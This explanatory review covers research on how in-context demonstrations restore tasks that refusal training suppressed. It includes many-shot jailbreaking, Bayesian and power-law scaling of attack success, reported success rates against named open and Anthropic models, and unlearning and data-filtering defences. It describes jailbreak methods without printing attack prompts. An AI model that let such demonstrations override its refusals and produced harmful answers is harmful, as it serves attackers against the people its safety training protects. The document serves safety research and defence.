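# Xhonneux et al. (2024): in-context learning can restore tasks a model was trained to refuse

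## What the paper asked and what it found

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to decline some requests. *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks* (2024), by Sophie Xhonneux, David Dobre, Jian Tang, Gauthier Gidel and Dhanya Sridhar, reported that a few ordinary text examples in the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model, can bring back a task that fine-tuning had taught the model to refuse. This account relies on later works that cite the paper.

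Any user can put examples in a prompt, so the finding is relevant to how well a trained refusal keeps working once a model is in public use.

### From pretraining to refusal

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers often use a response's negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, so less probable responses have higher values. With natural logarithms, a response with probability 0.9 has a negative log-likelihood of about 0.1, and a response with probability 0.01 has one of about 4.6.

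A pretrained model usually has some ability to sort film reviews by sentiment, because its pretraining text contains many reviews. A developer can improve this ability with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to imitate chosen responses. Each training example pairs a review with its correct label, and the training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that label more probable.

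Preference optimisation works from comparisons. The developer supplies two responses to the same prompt, marks one as better, and trains the model to favour it. A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the better response and y_l is the worse one. The model in training assigns the probabilities p, and a frozen copy from before training assigns p_ref. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The quantity falls as the gap between the two responses widens in favour of the better one.

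Refusal training is any fine-tuning, by either method, that teaches a model to decline certain requests, and a forbidden task is one the model has learned to refuse this way. According to Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, most safety fine-tuning drastically changes a model's likely output after a harmful request, from an unsafe answer to a refusal. To train a model to refuse the film-review task, a developer would keep the reviews and replace every label with a polite refusal. Suppose the model used to give the label "positive" a probability of 0.9 on a warm review, and now gives it 0.01 and the refusal 0.98. The negative log-likelihood of the correct label has risen from 0.1 to 4.6.

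Training could produce those numbers either by removing an ability or by suppressing it, which makes the behaviour less likely but leaves the ability in place. A model would give the same refusal whether or not it could still tell a positive review from a negative one. Xhonneux and colleagues doubt that removing harmful abilities is a realistic aim in general, because many skills are useful or harmful depending on the context and because a model might relearn harmful abilities from harmless ones.

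*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) provides direct evidence that a model's internal state can contain an answer the model refuses to give. A simple linear decoder, applied to the internal state at the token where the model refused, recovered the answer every time, although the model itself never gave it. An instruction caused the refusal in that experiment, so the result is little evidence of what fine-tuning does to a model's ability to answer.

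Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, define in-context learning as a model's ability to learn a new task, or get better at an existing one, from information in the prompt, with no update to its weights. That information often takes the form of demonstrations, also called shots, each of which pairs a request with a response. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) contains a typical harmless case from a standard sentiment dataset. The prompt gives one demonstration, a phrase about nothing happening with the label "negative", and then the phrase "a smile on your face" with its label left blank. The model has to infer from the demonstration that it should supply a sentiment label. A new prompt without the demonstration starts from the same weights, so what the model inferred does not carry over.

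### The logic of the test

In the general design, a researcher first confirms that a model can do a task, then fine-tunes it to refuse the task and checks that it refuses when the request comes alone. Next, the researcher puts demonstrations of the task before the same request. If the model does the task again, the refusal depended on the context, since the weights are the same in both cases.

A careful version of the test needs two scores, because a model can stop refusing and still get the reviews wrong. The refusal rate shows whether the model has stopped refusing, and accuracy on the reviews it does answer shows whether it can do the task again. Training the model on a second task that it should keep doing also helps, because otherwise a model that has learned to refuse everything would look like a success for the refusal training.

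*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) studies how to train selective refusal, not how to reverse it, but it shows how exact scoring can be with toy tasks. The fine-tuning data consisted of 90% examples of a task to refuse, with a special refusal token in place of the right answer, and 10% examples of a task to keep, with the answers unchanged. The refusal rate was the share of final predictions equal to the refusal token, so no one had to judge whether a response was a refusal. Accuracy on the kept task was a count of correct answers.

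With harmful tasks, someone has to judge the model's answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), which Xhonneux and Gidel co-wrote, points out that human raters disagree about what is harmful. It also describes a grey area between an outright refusal, an answer that sounds willing but is wrong, and an answer that does harm. Most studies use another language model as the judge, so their results depend on how good that judge is.

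The automated methods used to judge jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) vary in accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods for deciding whether a jailbreak had worked, using responses that people had already labelled. The best agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one dataset. On a harder dataset, which left out plain refusals, the weakest had a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the responses it counted as successful attacks were failures by the human labels. The six methods also define success differently. One checks whether a response shows a specified harmful behaviour, while another breaks the request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that the widely used GPT-4-based judges overestimate attack success by 27% on average.

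An error of that size could hide the effect the test is meant to measure. If demonstrations make a model sound more willing without making its answers more useful, a lenient judge will report that the forbidden task has returned. Classifying film reviews avoids this problem because each label is either right or wrong. A harmless task also lets the researcher choose the refusal training and measure the model's ability beforehand. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot with dangerous requests usually doesn't know what refusal training it had or how capable it was before.

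Schwinn and colleagues recommend narrow, easily scored problems for much the same reasons. One of their suggestions is a model fine-tuned to withhold a harmless item, such as a key, unless it receives a predetermined input. The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that progress on a simplified problem can create a false sense of security. For example, defences for image classifiers that withstood small, bounded changes to the pixels could fail against a simple change of colour. The same caution applies to sorting film reviews, because refusal training on one narrow task may be much weaker, or at least much less varied, than the safety training a large developer applies before release. A harmless test can show that demonstrations are able to override a trained refusal, but how often they override a particular commercial model's refusals has to be measured separately.

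### What a positive result establishes

A positive result shows that text in the prompt can override refusal training without any change to the weights. This is a stronger finding than showing that more fine-tuning can remove the refusal, because many people who can prompt a model cannot change its weights.

Restored performance does not by itself show that the model had the ability all along. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which studies models deliberately trained to hide abilities behind a password, distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself provide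 the capability. For example, asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because even a model that had learned no French could then look the words up.

The demonstrations might themselves supply the missing knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that a prompt can restore knowledge that a developer has completely removed, or supply knowledge that the model never had. In its example, someone has erased the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still has the concepts "big" and "striped" because they apply to other animals such as zebras. A prompt that describes a tiger as a big striped cat is enough for the model to reason about tigers again. Recovery from a prompt therefore doesn't prove that the original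 knowledge survived.

How serious this is for a refused task depends on what the demonstrations contribute. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish two roles for demonstrations in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the demonstrations only help the model identify a task it already knows, which works to some extent even when their labels are wrong. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. They found that, across three model families, task recognition did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, but task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more demonstrations.

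As a control for the film reviews, a researcher could scramble the labels in the demonstrations. If the model then stopped refusing and labelled new reviews correctly, the demonstrations could not have taught it which reviews were positive, so the skill must have survived the refusal training. With correct labels, it is harder to tell whether the skill survived or the model learned it from the demonstrations, particularly for a task so simple that a capable model might learn it from the prompt.

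A positive result also doesn't explain why the model stops refusing. One Bayesian proposal is that refusal training lowers the probability the model assigns to a task, and demonstrations raise it again. But there is no settled explanation of in-context learning in general. Anwar and colleagues describe two competing theories. The first is that models match the prompt against patterns stored during pretraining, and the second is that they have learned to run something like a learning algorithm on the examples in the prompt. They think existing versions of the first theory explain only part of what models do, and that most of the evidence for the second comes from controlled experiments on simple problems.

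### How later work uses the paper

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) cite Xhonneux et al. (2024) and three other works as evidence that in-context learning lets models relearn behaviours that fine-tuning had suppressed. One of the three is the study of many-shot jailbreaking, which overrides refusal training with a long prompt containing many demonstrations of compliance. The citation appears in a passage on how superficial the effects of training after pretraining can be. Arora and colleagues then ask whether fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge of the task unchanged.

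Anwar and colleagues cite the paper when they name jailbreaking as one use of in-context learning, alongside steering models towards desired behaviour and building capable software agents. All of these rely on the same flexibility, so it's hard to see how a developer could prevent jailbreaking and keep the benefits. Anwar and colleagues also raise the possibility that for every behaviour, some prompt will produce it, in which case preventing jailbreaks might be impossible. Theoretical work has shown that a fixed model of realistic size can, in principle, approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. However, the proof uses specially constructed weights and unrealistically long prompts, so it's unclear how much of the result applies to real models.

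In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann, Gidel and colleagues (2024) tested other models with an in-context attack, for which they cited the earlier paper. They used 40 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and graded the responses by hand because some were so far from normal text that they could confuse the automatic classifier. The attack succeeded on every request with Mistral-7B, 97.5% with Zephyr-7B, 85% with Phi-3-Mini, 42% with Gemma-2B and none with Llama 2.

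The in-context attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% among fairly small open models. The experiment did not examine why Llama 2 resisted it. A different attack, which automatically searches for a string of text to add to the request, got past Llama 2's refusals 42.5% of the time. The same study then retrained the models to resist attacks. Afterwards, the in-context attack failed completely on six of the seven retrained versions and succeeded 17.5% of the time on the other, a version of Phi-3-Mini.

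## Whether refusal training removes a task or makes it less likely

More demonstrations should affect a model that has lost an ability differently from one that has only stopped using it. Arora and colleagues derived a formula for the probability of a response after a given number of demonstrations. It separates the probability the model initially assigns to a task from how well the model has learned the task. If refusal training changes only the initial probability, it has suppressed the task, and enough demonstrations will bring the task back.

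### The Bayesian law

The formula treats a model as if it were working out which task a prompt comes from. A prior gives each task a probability before the model sees any demonstrations. Each demonstration also has a probability under each task. For example, a film review followed by the label "positive" is fairly probable if the task is to label reviews, and very improbable if the task is to refuse them.

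After each demonstration, Bayes' theorem multiplies each task's probability by the probability of the demonstration under that task, then rescales the results to add up to one. These updated probabilities, called the posterior, are the starting point for the next demonstration. The prediction for the next response is the average of all the tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

Arora and colleagues assume that all the demonstrations are identical, so a task that gives one demonstration probability P gives n of them probability Pⁿ. With the tasks divided into the demonstrated one and the alternatives, the posterior on the demonstrated task after n demonstrations is

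$$w_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

and the law gives the expected probability of the next example as

$$w_n P^+ + (1 - w_n) P^-$$

Here ρ⁺ is the prior on the demonstrated task and ρ⁻ is the prior on the alternatives. P⁺ is the probability of an example from the demonstrated task under that task, and P⁻ is the probability of the same example under the alternatives. K is the efficiency of in-context learning. Xhonneux et al. estimate K from the data instead of fixing it at one because real demonstrations contain many tokens, and some are more informative than others.

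Suppressing a task lowers its prior, ρ⁺, without changing P⁺, whereas removing it lowers P⁺. As long as P⁺ exceeds P⁻, the predicted probability approaches P⁺ as demonstrations accumulate, whatever the prior was. The predicted probability for a suppressed task should therefore return to its old level after a delay, while for a removed task it should level off below that.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each demonstration has a probability of 0.8 under the forbidden task and 0.4 under the alternative, and that K is 1. Each demonstration then doubles the odds in favour of the forbidden task. If refusal training has left that task with a prior of 0.01, the odds start at 1 to 99. They reach 64 to 99 after six demonstrations and 128 to 99 after seven, which makes the forbidden task more likely than the alternative. With a prior of 0.0001, the forbidden task becomes more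 likely after 14 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Posterior, starting from 0.01 | Posterior, starting from 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 56% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 14 | 99% | 62% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Making the prior a hundred times smaller adds only seven demonstrations, because the number required depends on the logarithm of the odds. Changing what the model knows has a larger effect. If training also cut the 0.8 to 0.5, each demonstration would multiply the odds by only 1.25, and a model with a prior of 0.01 would need 21 demonstrations instead of seven. The probability of a correct response would also level off at 0.5. If training made the two probabilities equal, demonstrations would have no effect.

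These numbers depend on every demonstration carrying the same weight. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed a later version in which each extra demonstration adds less evidence than the one before:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of demonstrations, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly that strength declines as demonstrations are added. The demonstrated behaviour becomes the more likely one when N reaches (−b/γ) raised to the power 1/(1−α). If α were 0.5 in the example above and the first demonstration still doubled the odds, this would take 44 demonstrations with the prior of 0.01 and 177 with the prior of 0.0001. Lowering the prior gives more protection under this version, but a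 long enough prompt still overcomes it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with five sets of yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The demonstrations were questions paired with the answers a person with the trait would give. On held-out data, the law's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities the model gave. They fitted the law to averages over many prompts, so it is less informative about the model's response to any single prompt.

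### What fine-tuning changed in small models

To find out which part of the law fine-tuning changes, Arora and colleagues began with models whose training data they controlled completely. They trained small models, the largest with 114 million weights, on equal amounts of text from five artificial sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, a random process that produces symbols according to an unseen state. Each source represented a task, and a demonstration was a short run of its symbols. When the researchers fitted the law to these models, the priors for the five sources were roughly equal, as expected from the equal amounts of training text, and K was higher for longer demonstrations. This is some evidence that the fitted values measure what they are meant to measure.

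The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from one of the five sources. Light fine-tuning moved the prior strongly towards that source and left the models' knowledge of the other four mostly unchanged. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the models gave to correct symbols from the other four. The prior moved abruptly once the amount of training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models.

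DPO changed more of the models' knowledge. Each training pair had text from the favoured source as the better response and text from another source as the worse one. The models became worse at predicting all five sources, including the favoured one. This is a known problem with DPO, which can make both responses in a pair less probable. The law and the rival formulas also fitted less well as DPO continued, so the law's estimates are least reliable for the models that DPO changed most.

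Training a model to favour one source is only a proxy for training it to refuse. The supervised fine-tuning data contained nothing from the other four sources, whereas refusal training includes the forbidden requests and trains the model to respond to them differently. The DPO experiment is a closer match because it explicitly made the other sources less probable. It is also the experiment in which fine-tuning did more than shift the prior, so the supervised fine-tuning results may overstate how much of a task remains after refusal training.

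### What instruction tuning changed in Llama

Arora and colleagues also compared the Base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had only pretraining, with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. They tested both on harmful requests from HarmBench and three sets of questions about undesirable personality traits. In every test, Instruct had a lower prior on the unsafe behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the posterior still rose until it levelled off near its maximum. They concluded that instruction tuning had changed the prior but not the task knowledge, perhaps because it uses so much less computation than pretraining.

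The personality questions are weak evidence for that conclusion, since answering "yes" or "no" doesn't require an ability that training could have removed. The HarmBench requests are a better test, but the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to a prepared response, not whether it could write a useful one itself.

Another problem with reading a prior off a fitted curve is that formulas containing no prior describe real models about as well. The researchers compared such formulas with the Bayesian law on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The average error, as a fraction of the mean observed probability, was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve.

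The Bayesian law extrapolated best on the artificial sources. Fitted to the first 5% of each curve and tested on the rest, it had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. That advantage depended on simplifying the law, since a fuller version with a separate probability for every pair of sources had an error of 0.182. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

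Even a perfect fit would not show whether refusal training removes a task or makes it less likely, because the law assumes that the model already knows a fixed list of tasks and that demonstrations can only make one of them more probable. If a model learned a task from scratch while reading the prompt, this would show up in the law as a rise in the posterior on a known task. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a sentiment task with swapped labels, where the model had to learn a new mapping from the demonstrations, and their law gave similar results. The same kind of curve can therefore appear whether a model is recovering an old behaviour or learning a new one.

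### Internal representations

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, provide evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3 8B to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes with made-up names. The model learned from demonstrations in the prompt in one condition and from supervised fine-tuning on the same examples in the other.

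Fine-tuning and demonstrations led to similar accuracy on new pairs but very different activations. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers clustered in two opposite directions, one for each class, and much of the variation between pairs within a class disappeared. Researchers call this a collapse of the representations. With demonstrations, the activations still varied with the numbers in each pair. Confavreux and colleagues found the same contrast in Qwen3-8B, a model from a different developer.

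*Representational de-collapse* (2026) examined what happens when demonstrations contradict earlier fine-tuning. In a simple controlled task, the demonstrations gradually overwrote what the model had learned from fine-tuning. They also reversed the representational collapse, making the activations rich again, much as they had been before fine-tuning. The overwriting was stronger in larger models, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that larger models needed more fine-tuning to shift their priors.

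The demonstrations did not change any weights, so the fine-tuned weights could still produce the richer activations. Fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to have erased the underlying processing. The richer activations are weaker evidence that the model still knew how to do a particular forbidden task. They show that it still distinguished between inputs, but a model can distinguish between two questions without knowing the answer to either.

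### How quickly retraining restores an ability

In an earlier paper, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden abilities by retraining models. They fine-tuned a model away from a task, trained it on that task again, and recorded how long it took to recover. A model that has kept an ability should recover it faster than a model without the ability can learn it.

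In one experiment, small models that had learned to count the letter "a" in strings were fine-tuned to count "b" instead. Retraining them to count "a" restored that skill within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting "b". In that case, fine-tuning could strengthen an existing skill and leave the ability to count "a" largely unchanged. When pretraining had included little practice at counting "b", recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had first learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and it reached perfect accuracy only with a higher learning rate.

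Jain and colleagues also restored some of the original ability without retraining. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the original task. They describe fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper", a small, localised change on top of a mostly intact ability. Higher learning rates sometimes changed the ability itself.

A second experiment used models that write simple children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. As a control, they trained a model that had never seen a twist during pretraining. Most of the fine-tuning worked poorly, leaving twists in 31% to 69% of stories before retraining. One method cut the rate to 12%, the same as the control's, so it gives the fairest comparison. After 30 steps of retraining, twists appeared in 44% or 56% of those models' stories,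 depending on the learning rate, and in 31% of the control's. After 3,000 steps, the rates were 75% or 81%, against 81% for the control.

The control ended up writing twists as often as the fine-tuned models did, so their recovery alone is weak evidence that they had kept the ability. Their reaching that rate faster than the control is better evidence. An experiment with demonstrations needs a similar control, a model that never learned the task and receives the same prompt.

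### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Shumailov and colleagues explain why such a control might succeed at the task. They divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, such as "striped", and theorems, which combine axioms, such as "tiger". Erasing a theorem leaves its axioms in place, so a prompt can combine them to restore the erased concept. A developer could erase "striped" as well, but the model would then be worse at reasoning about zebras.

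At best, unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the data, and a definition in the prompt would teach the concept to that model too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to keep a model away from a subject will also need to filter its inputs and outputs.

They give examples and no experiments, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. On questions about that material, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The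 filtered models answered these well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. They had never learned the material, so they got the answers from the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a prompt with 16 other questions and their answers. This helped the filtered models much less, particularly when they had to rate answers separately. The difference suggests that a more convincing test of a refused task would use one whose answers the demonstrations do not contain. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about capital cities. If the model sees the capitals of ten countries in a prompt and then correctly names the capital of an eleventh, it must have kept that fact, because nothing in the prompt supplied it. The case for suppression is therefore strongest when the refused task depends on specific facts, and weakest when a few examples might teach the task, as with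 film reviews.

Retraining distinguishes missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge more clearly. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the biology text. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models fine-tuned with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations when it processes harmful material. Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

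Filtering alone could not stop models from answering the biology questions when the abstract was in the prompt, but filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking resisted answering. None of the defences held against retraining combined with the abstract.

Slow recovery doesn't prove removal either, because recovery time depends on how easily a model can learn as well as how much it has kept. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and, periodically during pretraining, trained them to be worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion weights, these models needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model's performance as models trained only on filtered data, which had never seen the material.

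## How the effect grows with the number of demonstrations

The number of demonstrations a prompt can hold depends on the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. In early 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some held a million tokens or more, according to Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Researchers had already overridden refusals with a few demonstrations, and the longer windows let them try hundreds.

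In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the paper behind the post, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested models from 2023 with up to 256 demonstrations. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic has since replaced. The harmful behaviours were answers to dangerous requests, yes-or-no answers expressing traits such as psychopathy, and insults in reply to ordinary questions.

They report that the attack did not work on Claude 2.0 with five demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. With four demonstrations, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to fewer than 1% of dangerous requests in each of four categories. With 205, the rate was between 39% and 73%, depending on the category. The rate of insults rose sooner, passing 50% after about eight demonstrations, but took 256 to pass 90%. On the psychopathy questions, Claude 2.0 and four models from other developers gave the harmful answer almost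 every time after about 128 demonstrations.

### The power law

Counting harmful responses works poorly when they are rare. If a response becomes a hundred times more likely, rising from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a researcher who samples a few hundred responses will probably see none in either case. Its negative log-likelihood falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is easy to detect. Anil and colleagues therefore measured how the negative log-likelihood changed with the number of demonstrations, and found that it followed a power law for every behaviour they tested:

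$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and E denotes an average over many requests, each with a prepared harmful response. C sets the height of the curve, since with one demonstration the negative log-likelihood is C + K. The exponent α sets how quickly the model learns from the prompt. If K is zero, every doubling of n divides the negative log-likelihood by 2^α. K is the level the curve approaches as n grows, so a large K would keep the response improbable however long the prompt became. The K in the Bayesian law is a different quantity and stands for efficiency.

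The formula can't be used with no demonstrations, because its first term becomes infinite at n = 0. Anil and colleagues also fitted a bounded version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which starts at C + K and behaves like the ordinary power law once n is much larger than the constant n_c. This version fit the psychopathy answers well even with few demonstrations.

The pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 showed the same kind of curve on six harmless question sets, on subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense. This is some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in-context learning is a predictable result of training a model to predict the next token. They reproduced the power-law improvement with artificial data,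 which would help explain why the improvement isn't specific to harmful tasks.

Anil and colleagues also showed how a simple mechanism could produce a power law. In this mechanism, one part of a model averages a signal from each demonstration, and the rest of the model uses that average to choose its response. The average of n random signals differs from its long-run value by an error whose variance is proportional to 1/n. Because the response isn't a linear function of the average, the effects of positive and negative errors don't fully cancel. On average, this leaves a gap proportional to 1/n between the probability of a harmful response and its limit, which is a power law with an exponent of one. They left it to later work to test whether real models behave this way.

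Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful response. This pattern may not hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, a formula with the same exponent at every size fitted two harmless sets of questions well but did not fit the psychopathy questions. In that formula, model size changed only the level the curve approached.

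### What standard training changed

Anil and colleagues fitted the law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred responses. Both kinds of training raised C, so harmful responses became less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations. Neither reduced the exponent or changed K significantly, so adding demonstrations still made harmful responses more likely, at much the same rate as before.

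Reinforcement learning might have raised the curve only by making the model's probabilities more extreme, which can raise the negative log-likelihood of any response the model does not favour. The researchers tried to undo this by adjusting the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more or less even. The best setting lowered the curve slightly, by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

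To illustrate the effect of a higher C, suppose that K is 0 and α is 0.5. Reducing the negative log-likelihood to a level L then takes (C/L)^(1/α) = (C/L)² demonstrations, so doubling C quadruples the number needed. The table starts with a C of 4.6, which gives the harmful response a probability of 1% after one demonstration, and then doubles it. For simplicity, it treats the average negative log-likelihood as that of a single response.

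| Demonstrations | Probability with C = 4.6 | Probability with C = 9.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 10% | 1% |
| 16 | 32% | 10% |
| 64 | 56% | 32% |
| 256 | 75% | 56% |

The extra training makes the harmful response a hundred times less likely when the prompt contains one demonstration, but only reduces its probability from 75% to 56% when there are 256.

Lowering the exponent would make a much larger difference. With C at 4.6, the model has a 50% chance of giving the harmful response after 45 demonstrations if α is 0.5, but only after about 1,950 if α is 0.25. An exponent of zero would make demonstrations useless to an attacker. Anil and colleagues conclude that more of the same training would not protect a model at every prompt length, although it might be enough for a model with a limited context window. Their evidence that this training leaves the exponent unchanged comes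 from fairly short prompts, with no more than a few dozen demonstrations.

### Comparison with the Bayesian law

The same training gives less protection under the Bayesian law than under the power law. In the earlier example, where each demonstration doubled the odds, every hundredfold reduction in the prior added about seven demonstrations to the number needed. Under the power law, each hundredfold reduction adds more demonstrations than the one before. The table gives the number needed for an even chance under each law.

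| Starting probability | Bayesian law | Power law with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 45 |
| 0.01% | 14 | 177 |
| 0.0001% | 20 | 398 |

The starting probability means the prior on the forbidden task in the Bayesian law, but the probability of the harmful response after one demonstration in the power law. The two columns are therefore only roughly comparable, and their absolute numbers depend on the values chosen for the example. The important difference is how quickly each column grows. A developer who relied on the power law would expect much more protection from additional refusal training than one who relied on the Bayesian law.

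Existing data does not settle which formula is right. When Arora and colleagues fitted the formulas to real models, most of the differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. A close fit also does not guarantee good predictions. On their artificial sources, the bounded power law fitted the full curves about as well as the other formulas, with an error of 0.027. When they fitted it to only the first 5% of each curve, its error on the rest was 0.114, the highest of the four formulas and more than twice that of the Bayesian law.

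The two laws differ largely because the Bayesian law gives every demonstration the same weight. Under the version from Bigelow and colleagues, which gives later demonstrations less weight, the earlier example required 44 and 177 demonstrations, almost exactly the numbers in the power-law column. A Bayesian account of in-context learning is therefore compatible with the larger estimate of refusal training's effect.

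Bigelow and colleagues also came close to testing this directly. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations, to make a personality trait more or less likely before the model saw any demonstrations. They measured how many demonstrations it took for answers matching the trait to become more likely than the alternative. Their law's predictions correlated with the measured numbers at 0.97. This supports the idea that demonstrations have to overcome a prior, but a law with equal weights would also predict that a lower prior requires more demonstrations. Steering is also temporary, and refusal training may change a model in other ways.

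### Harmful answers and longer prompts

A harmful response can become more likely without the model giving a usable harmful answer. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of the harmful answer is roughly how often the model will give it. A written answer is different because its negative log-likelihood adds up over every token, and the model could express the same content in many other words. On the dangerous requests, the prepared responses had negative log-likelihoods of roughly 400 to 560 with one to 64 demonstrations. A model would almost never produce such an improbable text word for word, yet with 64 demonstrations Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to between 14% and 37% of the requests, depending on the category.

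Those rates don't measure how useful the answers were. Anil and colleagues used a refusal classifier to identify successful attacks, so a willing but wrong answer could have counted as a success. Some members of the team separately tested 200 HarmBench requests, using GPT-4 to judge whether each response showed the harmful behaviour or clearly attempted it. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests.

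Predictions for much longer prompts are also uncertain. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used for dangerous requests had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful responses had not levelled off at that length. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a context window of one million tokens, about 14 times as long, for all four of its latest models. If the power law still held with α at 0.5, 14 times as many demonstrations would offset a nearly fourfold increase in C.

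The law might not hold that far, because models can behave differently in very long prompts, whatever the prompts contain. Arora and colleagues left out the last 10% of each model's context window because many models performed worse there. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of length without demonstrations by adding up to 200,000 tokens of random text to requests for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell substantially from about 80%, while GPT-5's stayed high.

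The added text also made some of the agents less capable. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. With a prompt that long, a model might stop refusing a harmful task but still be unable to complete it.

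## Whether better training makes refusal last

Anil and colleagues found that standard training did not change the exponent of the power law, so more of it would only force an attacker to use more demonstrations. A different kind of training might do better. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argued that any real fix would make language models less useful, because the weakness comes from in-context learning, which much of their usefulness depends on.

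### In-context learning as virtual fine-tuning

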